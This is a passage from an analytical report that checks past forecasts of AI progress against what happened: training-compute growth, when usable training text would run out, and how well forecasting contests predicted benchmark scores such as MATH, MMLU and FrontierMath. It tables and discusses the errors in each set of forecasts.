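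| Fourfold a year | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

In July 2025, the largest publicly known training run was between the fourfold and fivefold projections. No larger run had become public by May 2026, so both projections were then too high, by factors of about 2.5 and 9. The projection based on a 3.4-month doubling time was too high by a factor of about 1,400.

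Nobody could have carried out a run of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world had AI chips equal to just over 15 million of Nvidia's H100 in January. Even at full theoretical speed, which chips never reach in practice, all of them together would have needed about a year and a half to finish the run. So Lohn and Musser were right that chip supply ruled out the old trend.

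Their own line started at 5.5 times the computing power used for GPT-3, so it ends even higher, at about 8,000 times that of the largest known training run. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that error comes from the growth rate and 20% from the starting level.

### One run, one company and all the world's chips

OpenAI counted the compute used to train a single model because it thought this figure was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* cautioned that the resulting trend describes only the best-funded projects. The compute used in a single run is also a poor guide to how much a company uses in total.

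Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. That is less than 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Much of the rest served users, but final training runs were also a small share of research and development (R&D) compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it paid for the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies.

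If a company can spend $20 billion a year on R&D compute, and a tenth of that pays for the final run, the most expensive run it can afford costs $2 billion. A forecaster who compares the price of the run with the whole budget will put the limit ten times too high. Carey partly allowed for this by including trial runs in the $10 million for AlphaGo Zero.

Forecasts can also anticipate the scale of a company's spending but overestimate how much goes into a single training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion within two years. As of July 2026, the most expensive known run had cost only hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* that spreads the cost of chips over their useful life.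 Yet Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Most of that money doesn't seem to have gone into single training runs.

| Quantity | Latest estimate | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 4- to 5-fold a year until mid-2025 |
| OpenAI's total compute | 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 | About 4-fold a year since 2023 |
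| All AI chips | More than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 | 2.5-fold a year in quarterly additions since 2024 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips newly sold worldwide was doubling about every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023 during the rush that followed ChatGPT. There is some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 doesn't conflict with this, because it covers the total stock of chips, including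 the 2023 boom.

A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, as it did in the most recent year, they would need every AI chip in the world within three to four years. Anyone who forecasts that the leading companies will keep growing at this rate into the 2030s has to explain where the chips will come from.

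### Why pretraining compute became a worse guide

Until about 2024, most of the compute in a training run went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Models with more pretraining were usually more capable, so compute was a good stand-in for ability. This also meant that when a company didn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI could estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

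Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because their scores may relate to compute differently. Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones with answers that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model also reasons through a problem at length each time someone uses it. Pretraining compute includes neither the reinforcement learning nor this reasoning. Total training compute includes the reinforcement learning but not the reasoning, so two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do.

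Even the count of operations in reinforcement learning understates spending compared with pretraining. Much of the training time goes to generating attempts, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu therefore assume that the same number of operations takes more chip time and costs more than in pretraining. A company could move half its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and report a run with fewer operations while spending just as much.

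AlphaGo Zero was an early case of this. Epoch AI left it out of its preferred trend because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual for a modern system in 2024. Reasoning models also learn partly from their own attempts, so that reason is now weaker.

Grok 4 is the usual example of a large run that brought little advantage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain this, since Grok 4 was itself a reasoning model. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. Those rivals had spent heavily on experiments to find out which training methods work, and the size of the final run doesn't reflect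 that spending.

The shift away from ever larger pretraining runs could be temporary. A company that has learned from experiments how to train well has more reason to pay for a very large run. Longer training times accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers use more chips to compensate.

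Operations per second have also become a worse guide to how many AI agents the world can run. Agents produce long sequences of text and actions, and how fast chips can do this depends on their memory and the connections between them as well as on arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only operations per second would have missed a large part of that increase. Demand still seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

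### Thirty models above 10²⁶ FLOP?

Forecasters also predict how many large training runs there will be. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. These counts matter to regulators because some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require extra scrutiny of models based on their training compute.

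The central projection assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year and that developers would publish 18% more notable models each year. Models built from the same pretraining run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, count as one entry.

Less than a month before the deadline, the public record includes far fewer than 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's latest full list, from mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only two with estimates above 10²⁶: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Another eight models on the list have no numerical estimate, and even if all eight were above 10²⁶, the total would be 11.

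That doesn't refute the projection, since the list is more than a year old and developers have released many models since. Epoch AI based the projection on models whose compute it could estimate, and that group shrinks when companies stop publishing details. A low count could mean developers did fewer huge runs, or only that they disclosed fewer. Outsiders can't tell which, so they may be unable to score the forecast even after its date passes.

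### Which assumption failed?

The main error in forecasts based on OpenAI's 2018 trend was the growth rate. It came from a period when researchers were moving from a handful of chips to hundreds, which was cheap and could happen only once. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed when training runs passed about 10²² FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters. The later estimate of 4- to 5-fold growth a year stayed accurate until at least mid-2025.

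The spending limits were sound as upper bounds, but nobody has yet spent enough to test them. The largest known runs cost far less than Carey's $20 billion limit for a company, so the limits can't have caused the slowdown that followed. Lohn and Musser were wrong to assume that rapid growth would end when an impossible trend did.

The assumption that causes the most trouble now is that pretraining compute is the right measure. Grok 4 still had the largest known training run a year after its release, while later models such as Claude Opus 4.6 could complete far longer tasks. Someone who forecast ability from the size of the largest known run would have expected much less progress that year. A company's total compute is a better measure of its effort, but it includes compute used to serve customers, and outsiders have to estimate it from power capacity and financial filings.

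Spending may still become the limit, but for whole companies rather than single training runs. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding.

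## Did training data run out when forecasters said it would?

Language models learn from text, and larger training runs usually need more of it. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the high-quality text available for training before 2026. Training sets reached the expected size at about the expected time, but far more text was usable than the researchers had assumed.

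### How much text does a model need?

Before 2022, training text didn't look like much of a constraint. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as its size, training data and compute increase. It concluded that extra compute should go mainly into larger models. By its estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

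OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text that average about 0.8 English words each). That is 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Google's PaLM used about 1.4, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested the finding on a new model, Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

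Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes in response to each batch of text. Developers usually lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the rate was still high when they took measurements early in a run. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made short runs look worse than they were. As a result, models trained with little compute seemed to need more text than they did, and the amount of text needed seemed to grow only slowly with compute.

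Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter, which became the usual rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the rule gives:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

Suppose a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, went entirely into pretraining. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 2 trillion parameters and need about 41 trillion tokens. Scaling up from GPT-3 by Kaplan's rule gives only about 2.2 trillion tokens.

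Under the new rule, the amount of training text needed grows as the square root of compute. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, training sets have to grow 2- to 2.2-fold a year, but the amount people write doesn't double annually. The amount of usable text therefore became a core assumption in forecasts of how long developers could keep scaling up.

The ratio of 20 is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality text.

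### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the stock of text. For one projection of demand, they extended the historical trend, in which language datasets grew by more than 50% a year and the largest had reached 2 trillion words. For the other, they applied the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of training compute.

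"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2022) estimated the supply of high-quality text by counting the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code. It assumed that these sources would make up 30–50% of a high-quality dataset, as they did in existing ones, with selected web pages supplying most of the rest. Dividing the word count by that share gave about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The paper therefore inferred the amount of good web text from the mix of sources developers were using at the time, rather than counting it directly.

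The median date for using up this text was early 2024 in the compute-based projection and mid-2024 in the historical one. Both 90% intervals ended in 2025. Low-quality text, which includes most of what people post online, was projected to run out between 2030 and 2050.

The forecast of demand was accurate. Meta trained Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, on about ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, or roughly 200 tokens for each of its 70 billion parameters. That is about 14 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words. This single training set exceeded the central estimate of the entire stock of high-quality text, almost exactly when the forecast said one would.

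Llama 3's training data, at eleven trillion words, is still within the forecast's range, so it doesn't refute the ceiling on its own. But developers didn't run out of data at that point, and the forecasters soon raised their estimate.

### Why the date moved to 2028

A second *Will we run out of data?* paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), or in 2028 if they trained models at the Chinchilla ratio.

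Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for the change. Other researchers had shown in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages could work better as training text than books and papers, which are far scarcer. Experiments had also shown that a model can learn from the same text several times. The table divides the 30-fold revision between these two reasons on a logarithmic scale, starting from the 2022 estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens.

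| Change | Factor | Share of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| More web text counts as high quality | 5 | 47% |
| Models can reuse text | 2–5 | 20–47% |
| Not explained by the summary | 1.2–3 | 5–32% |

This divides the gap between two estimates, not the error in either one, because nobody has measured the true stock of data. Still, the quality filter was probably the original forecast's worst assumption, and it was wrong by about a factor of five.

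A 30-fold increase in the estimated stock of text delayed the projected exhaustion date by only about four years. The delay was short because demand doubles every year, and at that rate it grows 30-fold in just under five years. Errors in the stock estimate therefore have a fairly small effect on the date. Even if the true stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, that adds only another year or two.

The revision also allowed for overtraining, which means training on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers do this because smaller models cost less to run, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that they now rarely train models at the Chinchilla ratio. For fixed compute, multiplying the tokens per parameter by *k* multiplies the text needed by the square root of *k*. Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times as much text, so the projected date for running out becomes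 2027, about a year earlier. Hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much, which moves the date to 2025.

The revision raised the estimated supply of text and, in some scenarios, the estimated demand too. It came only about thirteen months after the main experiments on repeated text, which were published in May 2023. Others kept the old date for longer. In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 still reported in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* that high-quality text could run out in 2026, two years before public text as a whole.

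### Using the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues ran about 400 experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained one model on 178 billion tokens of fresh text and an identical model on four passes through 44 billion tokens. The second model's error on new text was only 0.5% higher.

They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

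value = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))]

*U* is the amount of unique text and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × *U* |
| 4 | 3.7 × *U* |
| 16 | 10.5 × *U* |
| 100 | 16 × *U* |

Four passes over the same text are therefore almost as good as four times as much text, but no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. The true limit may be lower, because some models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through, which the formula doesn't allow for.

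Adding Python code to the training text also helped, by up to as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that contained only ordinary language.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough compute, models trained on raw web pages did better than models trained on any of the filtered versions tested, which suggests that developers may not need to filter web text at all. But it projects that the compute required could be as high as 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest known training run, so quality filters will still matter for some time.

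### Can models write their own training data?

The 2022 paper acknowledged that synthetic data (model-generated text) could make the stock of training data "virtually infinite", but said it was unclear how useful such text would be. Synthetic data has since proved useful under certain conditions.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained small models on a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They used another model to rewrite that text in new forms, such as questions and answers, and checked that the rewriting stayed faithful to the original. The rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the text. The two larger models, with 1.1 and 2 billion parameters, did better than models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh human text.

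That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the rewriting model was itself trained on a much larger collection of text, and some information from that collection may have ended up in the rewritten text despite the checks. Nobody outside the big laboratories can say whether the gain persists in a model a thousand times larger.

There is also good evidence that synthetic data can do harm. Yu and Xiong cite 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer parts of what the original models had learned. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a thousand, and a model mentions it at the same rate. If the model generates a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A model trained only on those documents could not learn it, and each later generation loses more facts in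 the same way.

These results are compatible. The losses come from letting models generate text freely and training on it repeatedly. Yu and Xiong, who found no sign of collapse, kept the human text in the training set and tied each new document to it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems avoids some of this harm, because developers can exclude wrong answers from training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of problems written by people and produced trillions of tokens of its own attempts, an expansion of around 100,000-fold. Repeating or rewriting text can't provide nearly as much. The attempts are less varied than fresh human text, since most cover the same limited set of problems, but they give developers a way to use compute when text is scarce. The 2022 projections left this out.

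### Had data already peaked?

In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever claimed, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (quoted in Yu and Xiong). Elon Musk made a similar claim in January 2025, according to SAP's *GenAI running on empty*.

Taken literally, the claim doesn't fit Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion tokens. Even Grok 4, trained a year later, would have needed only about 41 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, or a seventh of the stock. If xAI used ten times that ratio, as Meta did with Llama 3, Grok 4 would have needed about 130 trillion, which is less than half of the central estimate but more than the low end of the range. Both figures would be lower if Grok 4's total training compute includes any reinforcement learning.

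Sutskever may still have been right in a narrower sense. A company may be unable to collect all public text or use it legally, and the best text may run out long before the rest. Laboratories seem to be short of good text. In July 2026, *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, described AI companies buying used books in orders of up to a million. At 100,000 words each, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 0.3% of what a run like Grok 4's needs. That is too little to justify the trouble, so the companies must want the books for their quality.

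The supply of new human text may also be growing more slowly than the 2022 forecast assumed. The forecast had high-quality text growing by 4–5% a year and each internet user writing a constant amount. Since then, many people have started asking chatbots the questions they used to ask in public. 爱范儿 reports that monthly questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT came out. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Old text remains available, so these changes affect the growth of the stock much more than its size.

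Some languages are much closer than English to running out of training data. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of the world's web content, and the Chinese government has a 2028 plan to build national datasets (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*).

### The state of the forecast in 2026

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that developers could plausibly exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027, but that data as a whole would not run out by 2030. It found that the training sets of leading language models had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, faster than the Chinchilla rule requires.

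Its conclusion rests partly on an estimate that images, audio and video might increase the public stock tenfold or more. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. By the rule of 20, such a run would need about 800 trillion tokens, nearly three times the central estimate of all usable text. That study estimated that other media would only triple the supply, according to The Decoder, and rated data as the most uncertain of the constraints it examined. The two estimates differ mostly because it is unclear how much text a video is equivalent to as training data.

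Recent papers often describe pretraining as already short of data. Yu and Xiong write that text is replacing compute as the scarce resource. However, their figure of 10% of the recommended text refers to a future generation of models with about 100 times more compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) more cautiously places current practice between the compute limit and the data limit.

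The 2024 forecast can't be scored yet, since its interval runs to 2032. Its central date of 2028 was based on the largest training run reaching 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. If the largest runs have stopped growing, as the public record suggests, developers will run out of text later than forecast, regardless of how much text exists.

Outsiders can't tell whether a lack of text stopped training runs from growing. A run five times larger than Grok 4's would need about 90 trillion tokens at the Chinchilla ratio, which is probably available. Companies' shift of spending towards reinforcement learning and serving users explains the pause at least as well. But they may have made that shift partly because good new text had become hard to find. No published study has traced a slowdown in AI progress to a shortage of data.

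### Finite text and continued progress

Human text is finite, but that doesn't mean AI will stop improving once developers have used it all. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so a training set that keeps pace with compute must eventually include all the text on it. People can reasonably disagree only about when that will happen.

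The second claim also assumes that developers can't reuse text or generate more, that other media don't help, and that models won't learn to get more from the same amount of text. The original forecasters didn't believe all of these assumptions. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), a summary of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues called their assumptions "unrealistic" and gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The paper listed synthetic data, better filters and more efficient learning as reasons the forecast could fail, and the first two have already weakened it.

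That 20% was a rough judgement, an average of what some Epoch AI staff thought. A comment on *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described the group's view that data would probably not be a big obstacle as "more based on intuition than rigorous research". The researchers had a detailed model of when text would run out but almost no model of what would happen next, which mattered more for forecasting AI's abilities.

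News coverage tended to merge the two claims. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024) opened by warning that AI systems could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter. The researchers partly encouraged this, since their 2022 abstract also said that growth in models might slow, and one of them told PBS that the field might struggle to keep up its pace.

Events so far count against the stronger claim, though not decisively. In the first forecast, high-quality text would run out by the end of 2025. By then, models were completing programming tasks that take a skilled human several hours, and they have improved a great deal since. But by current estimates text hasn't run out yet, so this progress can't show what will happen when it does.

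Even then, progress would probably not stop abruptly. Epoch AI calculated that developers could keep training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens of text. The gains would match those from up to 100 times more compute at the Chinchilla ratio, after which improvement from scale would level off. Further progress would require new kinds of data or more efficient ways of learning. Epoch AI expected companies to find these because the companies would have a strong reason to pay for the research.

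That argument is weakest on how widely the substitutes apply. When Epoch AI wrote its revision, synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. A historian's judgement or a doctor's advice is much harder to check automatically. If a shortage of human text slows AI down, the effect should appear first in subjects like history and medicine, so scores in mathematics and coding would be a poor way to detect it.

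## What did forecasters get wrong about benchmark scores and milestones?

Some forecasters predict benchmark scores directly, because knowing how much compute and text developers will have doesn't tell them how well the models will do on a test. Enough of these forecasts can now be checked to show whether they tended to be too high or too low, and some forecasters wrote down their reasons.

### The first contest

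In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The other two tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool it.

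| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025. Google's Minerva almost reached that score three years early. Its score and the best MMLU score were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Progress was slower than they expected only on the benchmark that used altered images.

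Timing made the MATH error look especially bad. Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the record on the due date would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Records rise in jumps, so a small change in timing can greatly change the error of any forecast of a record on a fixed date. In this case, though, the 2023 score would have shown the error anyway.

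Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the second year's forecasts, including his own. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score was slightly lower than he had expected, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was higher, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again far underestimated the MMLU score. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

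Steinhardt listed his reasons in advance, which forecasters rarely do. For MATH, he named several possible improvements that he thought could plausibly add 14 points, bringing the score to about 64%. His median forecast was higher, so he left room for progress he couldn't itemise. The record rose by 19 points. He later attributed about 8 of them to training on step-by-step solutions, 5 to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2 to more data, and subtracted 1 because the new model was trained on less mathematical text.

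This breakdown of the error is informal, and the shares are guesses because OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4, the model behind both records. But the list did let Steinhardt identify two things he hadn't considered: larger models usually get more data too, and a new model could be worse than the old one in some respect.

### Higher scores from smaller inputs

Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in particular subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

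Prieto tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell in the crowd's distribution. If the crowd gave a 90% chance that a score would be lower than it turned out to be, the outcome was at the 90th percentile. For an unbiased forecaster, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles. If most of them are near the top, the forecaster's predictions tended to be too low.

Over all 69 questions Prieto found no bias. The picture changed when he separated the categories.

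| Category | Direction of the error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Forecasts too low |
| Computing power | Forecasts too high |
| Number of papers | Forecasts too high |
| Economic indicators | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

The lack of overall bias was therefore like the EIA's accurate total for oil use in 1990, which hid errors in each sector.

The combination suggests that forecasters misjudged how inputs turn into scores. Suppose someone predicts a benchmark score from the expected growth of computing power and research. Both grow less than expected, but the score is higher than predicted. Correcting only the inputs would lower a forecast that was already too low. The forecaster must have underestimated how much each unit of input would raise the score, perhaps because algorithms or training data improved faster than expected, or because the test was easier than it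 looked.

One problem with this explanation is that nobody knows whether the Metaculus forecasters derived scores from inputs. Another is that the compute questions were about chip prices and the total computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, rather than training compute. Prieto points out that most of those supercomputers run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Counts of papers over six months may also depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. So there is fairly good evidence that forecasters underestimated scores, but only weak evidence that they overestimated the relevant inputs.

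Forecasters had not always expected too little progress. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much. An earlier, smaller tournament showed no bias in either direction. In the 2023 data, forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high, as outcomes fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median.

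The crowd wasn't very accurate either. On Metaculus's scale, where a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, it averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. It did about equally well on questions less than a year ahead and questions about two years ahead. Short-range forecasts are usually easier, so this suggests that the questions themselves were hard.

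### The Olympiad and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters answered questions about the inputs to Cotra's model, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were a mix of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate. They made forecasts and then tried to change each other's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Institute's later report, scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

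Four of them were about what AI would be able to do. The table shows how likely each group had considered the actual outcome, according to the Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
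| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The chance that all four outcomes would happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance would have been about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but they weren't independent, since better language models raise all four results at once.

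Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed partly because not all of them had seen the latest results. Steinhardt notes that in the first round the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50%. The AI experts seem to have known about Minerva's result, and their first forecasts were much higher. The superforecasters raised theirs in the final round.

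The gold medal involved some luck. In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. A harder set could have delayed the medal. But this does little to excuse the 2022 forecasts, because by this argument AI already had the necessary ability before the competition.

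Later forecasters came closer. A small Metaculus question that opened in August 2024, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, had a median forecast of December 2025. The question counted only publicly available models, and the models that won gold weren't public at the time.

Across all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing changes, or extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly, though "no change" would have been a very poor forecast for MATH.

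### One year ahead in 2025

By the end of 2024, people were publicly arguing about whether AI progress was stalling. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast what would happen in AI in 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to grade the forecasts.

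The benchmarks cover machine-learning research (RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
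|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These ranges were about as wide as they should have been, except on Cybench. (The OSWorld figure may be too generous, because Epoch AI raised the result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.)

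The nearly perfect FrontierMath median overstates how accurate the forecasters were, because the errors of two groups offset each other. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median of forecasts made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high.

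The later group also started from a score that was too high. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, but the outcome was judged by Epoch AI's measurements, the best of which was 18.7%. Anyone who added an expected gain to OpenAI's figure would have been about five points too high because of the starting score alone.

Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, slightly below Cotra's forecast and about half the actual figure. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the answer. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

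Forecasters' accuracy on the benchmarks was little help in judging whose timelines to trust. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

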